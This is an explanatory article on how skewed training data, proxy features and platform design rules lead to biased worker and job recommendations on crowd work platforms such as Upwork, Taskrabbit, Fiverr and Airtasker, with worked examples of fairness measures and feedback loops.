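# How biased training data and design standards produce biased job recommendations on crowd work platforms

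## What is a job recommendation on a crowd work platform, and when is it biased?

Crowd work platforms are websites and apps that divide paid work among a large pool of independent workers or advertise it to them. No client (the person or firm that posts the work and pays for it) could read every worker's profile, and no worker could read every job post, so the platforms use software to decide which jobs a worker sees and which workers a client sees. Researchers call these recommendations biased when they serve some groups of workers, such as women or people in poorer countries, worse than others. But "worse" can mean several things, so a platform can pass one test of fairness and fail another.

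### The platforms and the people who work on them

Toloka is a microtask platform, where clients, called requesters, post short, cheap tasks such as labelling images and usually do not choose who does them. Amazon Mechanical Turk works in much the same way. Upwork is a freelance marketplace, where a client who needs a website, for example, looks through profiles, compares a few people and hires one of them. Fiverr and Taskrabbit are also freelance marketplaces, although Taskrabbit's work, such as assembling furniture or moving boxes, happens in person.

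Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, defines platform work as involving a client, a worker, and an algorithm that manages the assignment (*Platform work*). It also classifies platforms by how much the algorithm controls the worker. Some algorithms monitor workers rigidly, while others mainly connect them with clients and leave them more freedom.

Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 online workers in 15 EU countries for *Online platform work in the European Union* (Eurofound, May 2026). Most were men, of prime working age and highly educated. They mainly sold skilled professional services, and microtasks were a smaller part of their work. Men clustered in technical fields and women in teaching, writing and translation, as they do in the wider labour market. Respondents earned about EUR 20,000 a year from this work on average. Those born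 abroad earned roughly EUR 7,000 less than natives, a gap that could come from occupation, language, clients or ranking, which the survey does not separate. Software managed 43% of respondents under what Eurofound calls comprehensive control, which combines intensive surveillance, gamification and restricted autonomy.

The agencies surveyed a convenience sample, aiming for 300 to 500 workers per country. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) rightly warns against applying the survey's percentages to all platform workers, and adds that the survey cannot be used to determine how a change in ranking affects income. The survey also covers only the EU, while most crowd workers live in the Global South and most of their clients are in the Global North, according to Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and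 the Caribbean*.

### Three decisions that often run together

"Job recommendation" can mean showing jobs to workers, ranking workers for clients, or restricting who may take a task. Evidence about one of these decisions does not necessarily apply to the others.

Airtasker, an Australian marketplace for local jobs, used to show workers its open tasks from newest to oldest. It then added a relevance score that draws on the tasks each worker has viewed and searched for. Two people who open the list at the same time can now see different jobs at the top. If the system misjudges one of them, that person may never learn that a suitable job existed.

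A platform can also rank workers for clients instead of jobs for workers. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for a job, and the platform orders the bids for the employer by a reputation score that reflects the volume and strength of each bidder's past reviews (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025). Here the worker knows about the job and has applied, but an employer who reads only the first ten bids will never see one ranked fortieth.

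A restriction removes people from the list altogether. Clients impose some restrictions, such as the "U.S. only" filter that US clients can tick on Upwork, and platforms impose others. Taskrabbit's workers usually need three consecutive free hours in their calendars to show up in searches, according to Taskrabbit's *How Do I Get More Tasks?*.

Clients on microtask platforms usually don't compare profiles, so nearly all the sorting happens through showing and restricting. Freelance marketplaces use all three methods, and some newer tools combine them. Upwork tells clients that its AI recruiter picks out freelancers for a job and sends them invitations, so a single selection by the software affects both whom the client considers and who hears about the job.

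### What the platforms disclose about matching

According to Upwork's *Search for talent*, the search algorithm uses data from the platform, such as completed projects and client feedback, and what freelancers write about their services. Depending on the type of search, it may also use the client's query, filters and job post. In *What is a Job Success Score*, Upwork promises a higher place in search results to freelancers with a good Job Success Score, which is a percentage that reflects client satisfaction, contract outcomes and long-term client relationships. In a reply on its community forum, Upwork declined to disclose the exact rules for search order and said they were likely to change.

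Upwork has also put an AI agent called Uma into hiring. Ng and Jaffe (2026) announced in *Upwork Updates Spring 2026* that Uma Recruiter would now deliver a shortlist within six hours to clients on the Basic plan. Previously, only clients on the more expensive Business Plus plan had this service. Uma also interviews freelancers using the client's questions and, according to Upwork, scores every interview. In a test with a limited group of clients, Uma accepts search requests in ordinary language and briefly explains why each freelancer is a good match. Upwork says these explanations draw on the freelancer's description, skills, work history and client feedback. Reading and writing free text in this way is what language models do. Upwork's *Shortlisting* describes the recruiter as a beta whose results may be incomplete or inaccurate, and invites clients to give each suggested freelancer a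 thumbs up or down, which the company uses to refine later recommendations. Freelancers can't learn from these documents how much Uma's reading of a profile counts relative to the older signals.

Taskrabbit gives clients and workers slightly different accounts of what determines the list of Taskers a client sees. In *Why Can't I Find a Tasker?*, it tells clients that the list depends on factors like availability, work area, category and price. Its guidance for workers lists the same four factors and adds "business metrics". *How Search Ranking & Tasker Analytics Work*, last updated in May 2024, suggests what these are. Taskers who accept and complete more tasks rise in the search results, and those who rank higher typically receive more invitations. If they don't accept and complete those tasks, they drop again. The analytics cover the last 30 days. Refusing or cancelling tasks does no harm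 as long as a Tasker does it no more often than others in the city. Taskrabbit doesn't mention a language model in this guidance.

Fiverr gives freelancers a success score of up to 10. The score covers six areas, including communication, cancellations and on-time delivery, and compares freelancers with others in the same price range. Clients cannot see it, but Fiverr's *Success score* states that a critically low score reduces a freelancer's visibility. Fiverr's *Personalized offers (Briefs) for freelancers* describes a feature that sent each client's request to only a few people and focused on services with a score of 7 or higher. Fiverr has since replaced that feature with a tool called Mira AI Headhunter, so the threshold may no longer apply. Fiverr also has an AI search agent, Neo, which it says takes a client's project description and updates its recommendations during the conversation.

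Kesha (2024) tells sellers in *Understanding the Fiverr algorithm* that Fiverr personalises search results based on each buyer's behaviour. Freelancers who look up their own search ranking therefore may not see what a client sees.

For microtask platforms, a client's experience is more informative than a list of ranking factors. Williams and colleagues recruited workers on Toloka and used its filters to balance the number of participants from each country. Such a filter needs no score because a worker either meets the condition or doesn't. They note that very few platforms let them filter or locate workers by nationality, so this may be impossible elsewhere.

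### How a recommender works, step by step

A recommender system scores possible matches between workers and jobs and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Airtasker's system for ranking offers is a convenient example because the company has said what its model learns from.

A ranking model uses features, which are facts about each offer. Airtasker's *How our offer ranking system works* (2025) mentions price, ratings, experience in the task category and response rate, among others. The model learns to predict a label, which is a recorded outcome. At Airtasker, the label is which offer the customer picked. The company trained its model on past picks, and the model keeps learning from new ones. Training means searching for the weights on the features that best reproduce those choices. When a new task comes in, the model uses these weights to score each offer, then sorts the offers by score.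 The top one gets a "Top Offer" badge.

Suppose a simple model adds 0.8 for every star of a worker's average rating and 0.02 for every past task in the category, then subtracts 4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result, z, into a probability that the customer accepts the offer. A worker with 4.9 stars and 60 past tasks has z = 1.12 and a score of 0.75. A newcomer with a perfect 5.0 and only 5 past tasks has z = 0.10 and a score of 0.52. The newcomer has the better rating but ranks second because past customers tended to choose experienced workers.

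Airtasker reports that Top Offers are around twice as likely to win the task. This is weaker evidence that ranking influences customers than it appears, because a model that predicts choices well would put the likely winner on top even if no customer noticed the badge.

Some rankings involve no training. A reputation score of the kind Freelancer.com uses can be a hand-written formula, and any bias in it would come from its design. When a recommender is trained, the choice of label matters a great deal. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that job recommenders typically predict clicks, applications or hires, none of which is the same as the job seeker's welfare. In its model, a vacancy's value to a worker depends on how good the job is and how likely the application is to succeed, so ranking by only one of these generally doesn't give the best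 result. A wonderful job with a 1% chance can be a worse suggestion than a decent job with a 30% chance. On Timee, a Japanese platform for single shifts, the recommender picks the jobs that workers are most likely to mark as favourites. According to *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), this concentrates attention on a small subset of jobs, including some that already have plenty of followers and few openings.

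Recommenders also differ in the data they use to match workers with jobs. *Content-based matching* compares the text of a worker's profile with the text of the job. If a job post lists four skills and the profile contains three of them, a simple version gives a score of 0.75. This version gives a worker no credit for a skill listed as "captions" if the client wrote "subtitles", though a language model would probably match the two. *Collaborative filtering* uses the choices of similar workers. Suppose two people have each taken both transcription and translation jobs, and one of them then takes a subtitling job. The system will suggest subtitling to the other, even if their profile doesn't mention it.

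Upwork appears to base its recommendations on both text and workers' behaviour. In Hussnain A's (2024) forum thread, Arjay M, apparently replying on the company's behalf, explained that job search matches a worker's query to the category, skills, title and description of job posts, while the feed of recommended jobs also depends on how the worker has used the site. Using a worker's own history becomes collaborative filtering only when the system also uses other people's histories. The difference matters for new workers, who have a profile to compare but no past choices that a system could use to find similar workers.

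### Three meanings of bias

People who call a recommender biased may mean that it gives *different treatment* to otherwise identical workers. For example, it might give different scores to two profiles with the same skills, ratings, prices and history because one has a woman's name and the other a man's. This test compares individual pairs of profiles, so a system can pass it even when women as a group do badly.

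They may instead mean *unequal results between groups*, whatever the cause. The usual measure is the selection-rate ratio, which divides the rate at which one group gets selected by the rate for the most-selected group:

selection-rate ratio = (selected ÷ total in the group) ÷ (selected ÷ total in the most-selected group)

Of 200 men, 50 reach a shortlist (25%), compared with 18 of 100 women (18%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72.

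US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is below 0.8. Two more women on the shortlist would have raised it to exactly 0.8, which shows how rough the rule is with small groups.

The third meaning is *unequal accuracy*. A model may find nine in ten of the suitable men but only six in ten of the suitable women, perhaps because it learned from few women's records. A model that is equally good at finding suitable men and suitable women can still recommend the two groups at different rates. Suppose the records mark 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women as suitable, and the model recommends 80% of the suitable people in each group and nobody else. It then recommends 40 men and 24 women, a ratio of 0.6, which is far below four fifths. Whether that is acceptable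 depends heavily on whether the records were right about who was suitable.

Selection rates count who is on a list and ignore where on it they stand, which is a serious omission when clients read from the top. Exposure fills the gap. It is the share of attention that a worker or job receives because of its position, and researchers often estimate it with a discount that shrinks as the rank number grows:

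attention at a given rank = 1 ÷ log2(1 + rank)

Rank 1: 1 ÷ log2(2) = 1.  
Rank 7: 1 ÷ log2(8) = 0.33.

So the worker in seventh place gets a third as much attention as the worker in first place. Dividing each value by the sum for the whole list gives that worker's share of the attention.

Suppose a platform shortlists three men and three women from a pool of 30 men and 30 women. The selection rate is 10% for both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the shortlist passes the four-fifths rule. But the men hold ranks 1 to 3 and the women ranks 4 to 6. The attention the men receive adds up to 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, and the women's adds up to 0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36 = 1.17 (allowing for rounding). Men therefore get 64% of the exposure and women 36%, even though both groups were selected at the same rate.

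The discount is an assumption about how people read, and real clients may read further down the list, or less far, than the formula implies. If the client in the example sees only the top three, the women get no exposure. This is a realistic case, since Upwork's recruiter puts forward the best three to five matches.

### The claim under examination

Williams and colleagues, who surveyed 100 Toloka workers in Latin America and the Caribbean, claim that biased datasets and biased design standards contribute to biased job recommendations on crowd work platforms. The datasets are the training data, including past hires, clicks and ratings.

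A design standard here means a rule or assumption that designers build into a platform about what counts as a good worker, a good match or normal working behaviour, not a technical standard published by an engineering body. Taskrabbit's rule about three free hours in a row is one example. Its 30-day window is another, since it treats steady recent activity as the sign of a worker worth showing. Such rules would apply even if the company had never trained a model. A parent with two free hours between school runs would still usually be missing from the search if Taskrabbit deleted every past booking. Williams and colleagues also argue more broadly that designers often build crowd work platforms from a "Global North" perspective, which may not suit the way people work elsewhere.

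Training data or design standards contribute to biased recommendations only if they make the recommendations more unequal than they would otherwise be. Clients can prefer men, or people from their own country, without any influence from software, and a client who skips past foreign names will produce unequal hiring under almost any ranking. Showing that the data or design contributes requires a comparison, either with a different version of the system or between workers who differ in only one respect. A single worker's experience can hardly show this. Wang observes that a worker may become less visible because clients want something else, demand has fallen, the profile has changed or the platform has intervened, and the worker may see only that the invitations have stopped.

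## How does skewed data lead a recommender to favour some workers?

A trained recommender reproduces the patterns that best predicted past hires, clicks and ratings, even if they are unrelated to the quality of the work. Clients' prejudice or gaps in the records can create these patterns. A platform may have little data on a group because few of its members have worked there, or no data on how some workers would have performed because no client ever saw them.

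### Labels that record clients' prejudice

If clients hire or rate some workers unfairly, a model that accurately predicts hires or ratings will reproduce that unfairness. Amazon once built a tool to screen its own job applicants, and the tool favoured men. Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* that the tool learned from past hiring data, and that Amazon had hired more men than women. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) report in *Hiring as Exploration* that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women", for example in a mention of captaining a women's crew team.

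In *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, Zheng (2025) simulated hiring on a freelance marketplace. Zheng collected profiles from Freelancer.com and had a language model write new ones in their style. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw two profiles side by side and chose the freelancer they would rather hire. The two profiles had the same rating, completion rate, hourly rate and tagline, and closely matched descriptions, but the names suggested different countries or genders.

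Participants made 1,980 such choices. They preferred American men to Indian men in 299 of 488 cases (61%) and American women to Indian women in 276 of 499 (55%). If a platform trained a model to predict the choices between men from the difference between the two workers' scores, the model would learn to score Americans 0.46 higher (the natural logarithm of 299/189). If the model also added 0.02 for each past task, an Indian man would need 23 more tasks than an otherwise identical American man to get the same score.

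Gender made no significant difference. Participants chose the woman in 52% of comparisons between two Indian freelancers and 52% of those between two Americans. Zheng could have missed a small preference, since the 95% confidence interval for the Indian profiles runs from about 48% to 56%. The participants also had no real job to fill, and some may not have known whether an Indian first name was a man's or a woman's.

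### Do people rate identical work differently?

A platform may train its model on ratings instead of hires, and Zheng did find a gender gap in ratings. Among 12,799 Freelancer.com profiles, where software guessed each freelancer's gender from their photo, women had 51% higher odds than men of having an imperfect rating. For Indian freelancers, Zheng's estimates imply that about 58% of the men and 48% of the women had only five-star ratings.

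Zheng suggests that clients judge women more strictly once they have worked with them. But this part of the study compares different people doing different jobs, so it can't show that clients rate identical work differently. Zheng's regression includes gender and country but not the number of reviews, which could also explain the gender difference in ratings. Women had 19% more reviews than men, and every extra review is another chance of an imperfect one. The country results fit this explanation too, since Americans had 56% fewer reviews than Indians and 38% lower odds of an imperfect rating. Hannák, Wagner and colleagues also found correlations between ratings and workers' perceived gender and race on Taskrabbit and Fiverr, but it would take an experiment to establish whether clients rate identical work differently.

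Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems*, ran four experiments on Mechanical Turk and analysed ratings from 818 people. Participants read a critique of a school essay or, in the last experiment, a musician's biography. They also saw the name and photo of the supposed writer, a freelancer who appeared to be black or white and male or female, and then gave the work one to five stars. In the three experiments for which the paper reports averages, good work received between 0.32 and 0.85 stars more than poor work, so participants were paying attention. Race and gender made no significant difference in any experiment. The largest gap was 0.07 stars, and a Bayesian analysis indicated that any bias was very likely below 0.2 stars.

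In *An Experimental Study of Bias in Platform Worker Ratings* (Jahanbakhsh, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2020), participants did a task with two simulated co-workers, who varied in gender and performance, and then rated them. When the two co-workers performed about equally, participants rated low-performing women below low-performing men. When one clearly outperformed the other, participants favoured low-performing women over men who did just as badly, so the results are hard to describe as a general penalty for women.

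The results may differ because Thebault-Spieker's participants only read a finished text, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' participants had worked with the people they rated. Clients usually have some contact with a freelancer, so Thebault-Spieker's null result may not apply to them. But neither experiment involved paying clients on a live platform, so I would not put much weight on either as an estimate of bias in real platforms' ratings.

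### Groups with few records

Suppose clients tend to hire 30% of applicants from each of two groups, but the platform has records of 1,000 applicants from one group and only 40 from the other. The standard error of the recorded hiring rate is 1.4 percentage points for the large group and 7.2 for the small one, so chance could easily move the small group's recorded rate to 23% or 37%. At 37%, the platform recommends these workers often, collects many new records and soon finds that the rate was too high. At 23%, it recommends them less often, so it is slow to collect the records that could correct the rate. Errors in a small group's favour therefore tend to disappear faster than errors against it.

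A group with few records also has little influence on the model's weights. Suppose slow replies predict poor work among 950 workers who live in or near their clients' time zone, but not among 50 workers who are asleep when the messages arrive. A model with a single weight for response time will fit the 950 and penalise the 50 for their slow replies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term aggregation bias for cases like this, where a system draws the wrong conclusions about some people and so makes worse decisions for their group.

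### Workers whom clients never saw, and workers who left

A platform can tell whether clients would hire a worker only if it shows them that worker. Suppose it showed clients 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and clients hired 24 of the men and 8 of the women. Among the workers clients saw, the hiring rate is 40% for both groups. But if the platform counts the workers clients never saw as "not hired", the rates become 24% and 8%, and a model trained on this data will learn that men are three times as likely to be hired.

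Leaving out the unseen workers avoids this mistake but doesn't supply the missing outcomes. A check against the platform's own records may not reveal the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that only recommended items receive feedback, which skews the test data as well as the training data.

Li and colleagues measured how much the treatment of missing outcomes can matter, using applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company knew whether an applicant would get and accept an offer only if it had interviewed them. The researchers compared two models for choosing interviewees. One used ordinary supervised learning and picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

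score = estimated chance of a hire + bonus for uncertainty

If each group's estimate gets a bonus of one standard error, a group estimated at 30% from 1,000 records scores 31.4%, and a group estimated at 27% from 40 records scores 34.0%. The smaller group ranks first, which gives the company a chance to learn more about it.

Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the company's recruiters interviewed. Their share fell to 4.2% with supervised learning and rose to 24.3% with the uncertainty bonus. Both models used the same company's records, so much of the difference came from how they handled what those records left out. These results come from corporate recruitment, and the numbers may differ on a freelance marketplace with thousands of small clients.

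When workers give up and leave the platform, their future outcomes are also missing from its data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reprints a simulation in which only people who receive a recommendation stay on the platform. The simulation's active users become less representative over time because those who remain were interested from the start.

Missing outcomes can also favour the group that clients overlook. If clients hire a woman only when she is clearly better than the men, the women who have ratings will be unusually good. A model trained on those ratings could then overestimate women who have never had a job on the platform.

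### New workers

New workers have no outcomes yet, so the platform must assume something about them. A common statistical method blends a worker's own ratings with the average for similar workers. Suppose a platform gives that average the weight of ten ratings and defines "similar" partly by country. Two newcomers come from countries with averages of 4.8 and 4.6 stars. After five perfect ratings, the first has a blended score of (10 × 4.8 + 5 × 5) ÷ 15 = 4.87. The second needs 20 perfect ratings to reach the same score.

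Clients can make similar assumptions themselves. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) describes an earlier model by Monachou and Ashlagi in which some employers underestimate minority workers who have no reviews. Accurate reviews would gradually correct this, but workers get reviews only after being hired. A group can therefore do worse simply because its members wait longer for a first job.

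### Stereotypes in profiles and job posts

Recommenders can also learn from text which kinds of people usually do which kinds of work. The online freelancers interviewed for *Platformization of Inequality* (2023) felt that clients offered men and women different work. One said people still see men as more technically astute, and another counted three male secretaries at the law firm of over 500 employees where they had worked. If these impressions are right, profiles and job histories will contain the same pattern, and a model could match a woman's profile to administrative jobs more readily than that of a man with the same skills.

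Kumar and colleagues point out that recruitment depends heavily on text, some of it personal and sensitive. A language model, such as the one that apparently processes profiles for Upwork's recruiter, may have learned biased associations from text written outside the platform. Correcting the platform's own hiring records would not remove those associations.

### How a small rating gap becomes a larger gap in work

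Suppose two groups do equally good work, but clients give a perfect rating to 95% of Group A's jobs and 90% of Group B's. The platform promotes workers who receive ten perfect ratings in a row. If ratings are independent of each other, the shares who qualify after ten jobs are:

Group A: 0.95^10 = 0.599, or about 60%.  
Group B: 0.90^10 = 0.349, or about 35%.

The ratio of the two groups' perfect-rating rates is 0.95, well above four fifths, but the ratio of their promotion rates is 0.58 because the rule compounds the small gap ten times.

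In the next period, promoted workers get 20 jobs each and everyone else gets 10. The average worker then gets:

Group A: 0.599 × 20 + 0.401 × 10 = 15.99 jobs.  
Group B: 0.349 × 20 + 0.651 × 10 = 13.49 jobs.

Group B gets about 16% fewer jobs per worker for equally good work.

If every imperfect rating is four stars, Group A averages 4.95 stars and Group B 4.90. The rating experiments can't rule out a gap this small, since even the 0.07-star difference that Thebault-Spieker and colleagues found was not statistically significant. A similarly small gap accompanied lower pay on one home-services platform, where non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars to white workers' 4.79 and earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*.

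A feedback loop begins when the platform learns from the jobs that its own promotion produced. Suppose it retrains its model and finds that clients hired promoted workers twice as often as others. If it mistakes this for extra demand, it may double their visibility again. Promoted workers now get 40 jobs and everyone else still gets 10, so the averages are 27.96 for Group A and 20.46 for Group B. Group B's shortfall has grown from 16% to 27%, although nobody's work or ratings have changed. (If the total number of jobs is fixed, everyone's count shrinks in proportion and the percentages stay the same.)

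The platform could also update its list in other ways, with different results:

| What the platform does after each period | Group B's shortfall in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Treats extra hires as extra demand and doubles promoted workers' jobs again | 16%, 27%, 34% | Levels off at 42% |
| Judges everyone afresh on their latest ten ratings | 16%, 16%, 16% | Stays at 16% |
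| Lets workers keep a promotion and gives the others ten more jobs to earn one | 16%, 14%, 11% | Falls towards zero |

The shortfall in the first row levels off because promoted workers eventually get nearly all the jobs, and Group B has 42% fewer promoted workers. In the last row, nearly everyone eventually earns a promotion, which also means clients can't use promotion to tell workers apart.

The shortfall can disappear from the records while the harm continues. If everyone without a promotion leaves after the first period, 60 of every 100 workers in Group A remain, compared with 35 of every 100 in Group B. Each remaining worker gets 20 jobs, so the two groups have the same number of jobs per active worker.

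### When a loop grows, levels off or corrects itself

Research on recommenders suggests that feedback loops can either increase or reduce bias. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated users' responses to recommendations and fed them back into the system. Popular items became more dominant, and the effect was generally stronger for users from the minority group. But Pagan (2023) concludes in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. In a labour-market simulation described in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024), a public employment service used a biased model to decide which jobseekers to help, and inequality between the simulation's two groups had fallen by the end. The simulation also showed a trade-off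 between long-term fairness goals.

How long an employer favours one worker over another can depend on whether failures or successes reveal more about a worker. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models an employer choosing between two workers, A and B, where A seems very slightly more likely to be good. The employer tries A first. If successes reveal more, each day without one lowers the employer's opinion of A until it matches the opinion of B, and the employer then treats them equally. If they started out almost equal, this happens almost immediately.

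When failures reveal who is a bad worker, each day without one makes A look better, and B gets a chance only if A fails. Suppose each worker has about a 70% chance of being good, and bad workers fail at once. A keeps the job permanently 70% of the time. B gets to try the other 30% of the time and keeps the job in 70% of those cases, or 21% overall. A tiny initial difference therefore leaves B with less than a third of A's expected work. Bardhi and colleagues show that flexible wages don't remove the gap and that it widens when jobs are scarce.

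The ten-ratings rule resembles the case where failures are informative. When 90% or more of ratings are perfect, the platform learns little from another perfect rating, but a single imperfect one ends a worker's run. The comparison is loose because the model's employer hires one worker at a time, while a platform can promote many at once.

A loop can also arise when the ratings themselves are unbiased. Che, Kim and Zhong (2020), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, study sellers whose quality changes over time and whose ratings update only when somebody hires them. The share of well-rated sellers who really are good is:

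share = 1 − d ÷ (2d + h × c)

Suppose sellers switch between good and bad at a rate of 0.1 per month, and each transaction has a 0.5 chance of correcting a wrong rating. If clients hire one group's well-rated sellers twice a month, 92% of those sellers are good. If clients hire the other group's well-rated sellers once a month, 86% are good. Clients then have reason to trust the first group's good ratings more, so they hire from it more often and keep its ratings up to date.

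More hiring has the opposite effect among badly rated sellers. It lets good sellers correct undeserved ratings, so those who still have a bad rating are more likely to deserve it, and clients lose interest in them. Che and colleagues find that the discriminatory outcome occurs only when clients and sellers can match easily and ratings correct errors at a moderate speed. Making sellers easier to find could therefore create discrimination in a market that had none.

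Workers' reactions can strengthen a feedback loop. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) models firms that set different hiring thresholds for different groups. Workers in the disfavoured group respond by investing less in their skills, so the firms' initially mistaken belief about the group starts to come true. Smit and Santos simulated something similar with two groups of 20 providers, where clients wrongly gave bad ratings to some of the marginalised group's good work. With 30% of that work misrated and only half of the search results reserved for well-rated providers, the dominant group mostly made an effort and the marginalised group did not. Both groups made an effort when all the results were reserved for well-rated providers.

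More promotion isn't always fairer. Smit and Santos found that once both groups were working hard, reserving still more places for well-rated providers gave clients better service but reduced the marginalised group's share of the work. They assumed thin profit margins and ratings that reflected only a provider's latest job, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to any real platform.

New data about overlooked workers can weaken a feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends showing more varied options where the system is uncertain, which improves learning and spreads exposure more fairly. Displaying past ratings may strengthen the loop. In the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, showing participants the average of other raters' scores made their own ratings more extreme, so a worker's early ratings could influence later ones.

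### Does the model only predict what clients want?

A platform might object that a model trained on actual hires simply predicts clients' preferences. If clients prefer experienced workers, ranking those workers first saves everyone time, and a different ranking would only lead to more rejections. The study by Li and colleagues gives this objection some support. An estimated 32% of the applicants chosen by supervised learning would have been hired, compared with 27% for the model with the uncertainty bonus, although supervised learning selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

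But the company's recruiters managed only 10%. Among the applicants the company interviewed, those a recruiter would have been likely to select were no more likely to be hired, and perhaps slightly less likely. A model trained to copy the recruiters' choices would have been poor at predicting whom the company hired. A model trained on clicks and invitations on a freelance marketplace might have the same problem.

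Hires also depend on which candidates the platform shows employers. *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012) describes an experiment on oDesk, now Upwork, that gave one group of employers algorithmic recommendations of candidates. For some jobs, the recommendations led to a nearly 17% increase in the share of vacancies filled. Some of those hires would not have happened without the software, so a model later trained on them would partly learn from the effects of earlier recommendations. The experiment doesn't show which groups of workers gained or lost.

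Even an accurate prediction can exaggerate a preference once the platform turns it into a ranking. In Zheng's experiment, 39% of participants chose the Indian man over the American. Suppose a model learns this preference and ranks five Indian and five American men who are otherwise identical. It scores every American above every Indian, so all clients who ask for a shortlist of three see only Americans, even though about four in ten of them might have picked an Indian.

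## How can a system that never sees gender or race still treat groups differently?

To stop its model from copying clients' prejudices, a platform could delete gender, race and other protected attributes (characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination) from the training data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. It stops the model from using gender directly, as some job boards have done, but it leaves proxy variables, features that correlate with a protected attribute. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives occupation as an example. Where men and women tend to do different work, a model trained on occupation data without gender can still reproduce old patterns of gender bias.

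### A rule that never mentions the group

Suppose a platform offers its best tasks to everyone available at night. 60 of 100 workers in Group A are available then, compared with 30 of 100 in Group B.

selection-rate ratio = 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

The ratio is far below four fifths, even though the rule treats any two workers with the same hours identically. Deleting all records of group membership would not change any offers.

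Night availability is a poor way to guess someone's group. Guessing A for every night worker and B for everyone else would be right for 60 + 70 = 130 of the 200 workers, or 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even a weak proxy can halve a group's chances if the platform relies on it heavily.

Real workers face such rules. Williams and colleagues cite news reports about Venezuelans who had to stay connected at all hours because well-paid tasks appeared at times that didn't suit their time zone. Research reviewed in *Platformization of Inequality* suggests that childcare and housework often prevent women from bidding on better-paid jobs that need a quick turnaround or long uninterrupted stretches of work.

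### Why weak clues add up

A model usually has many features, and together they can identify a group much better than any one of them. Suppose each yes-or-no fact about a worker points to the right gender 60% of the time. A majority vote of five such facts is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. (This assumes that the facts are independent of each other within each gender. Overlapping clues, such as country and time zone, add less.)

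Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models could infer ethnicity and gender from 4,100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, and those for the same job differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies they listed. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. Languages didn't help it identify gender, for which its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was 0.47. That score rose to 0.77 when activities were added, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped hobbies, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so real profiles would probably reveal less.

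These details also affected how 18 language models scored the résumés. Men's résumés ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, and Chinese men's ranked highest overall. On average, the best- and worst-placed groups differed by six or seven percentage points in how often their résumés got the top score for a job.

Even word choice can reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell men's résumés from women's, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Gemini. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a random woman's, so 0.5 is guesswork. The best clue was *Fachkraft*,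 a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. Ethnicity was almost undetectable. If a freelancer gives a chatbot their name and asks it to write their profile, the text could contain similar clues. Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to detect gender is not evidence of discrimination.

A model that never sees gender can still learn bias against women from its training labels if other features predict gender. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by falsifying training records. In an income dataset whose other features predict gender with an AUC of 0.93, they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners. Before the change, a model that never saw gender correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 8 percentage points. After it, the gap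 was 21 points. Falsifying the same share of labels in an employment dataset whose features predicted race only weakly (an AUC of 0.68) left a gap of 5 points.

Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing a disadvantaged group's records from the training data usually made little difference to this gap. None of their datasets came from a hiring platform, but the results suggest that having few records of a group may do less harm than prejudiced labels and strong proxies.

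### What a platform knows about its workers

Malt, a freelance marketplace, ranks freelancers partly by response rate, and by geographic area if the client enters one. *How can I increase my ranking in the list of professionals shown*, from the services marketplace Bark, recommends a good profile picture. Wombatech's *how upwork search feature helps clients freelancers quickly connect*, a copy of an Upwork article, lists search filters for location, languages and level of English. In the table, "possible" means only that a platform could hold and use the feature.

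| Feature | Whom it may stand for | Use in recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Country | People of a particular nationality or ethnicity | Documented: a search criterion on Malt and a client filter on Upwork |
| Language | People of a particular nationality or ethnicity | Documented as a client filter on Upwork |
| Working hours | Parents, carers, people in distant time zones | Documented: Taskrabbit's three free hours in a row |
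| Response time | Carers, people in distant time zones | Possible; Malt and Airtasker use response rate, which is related |
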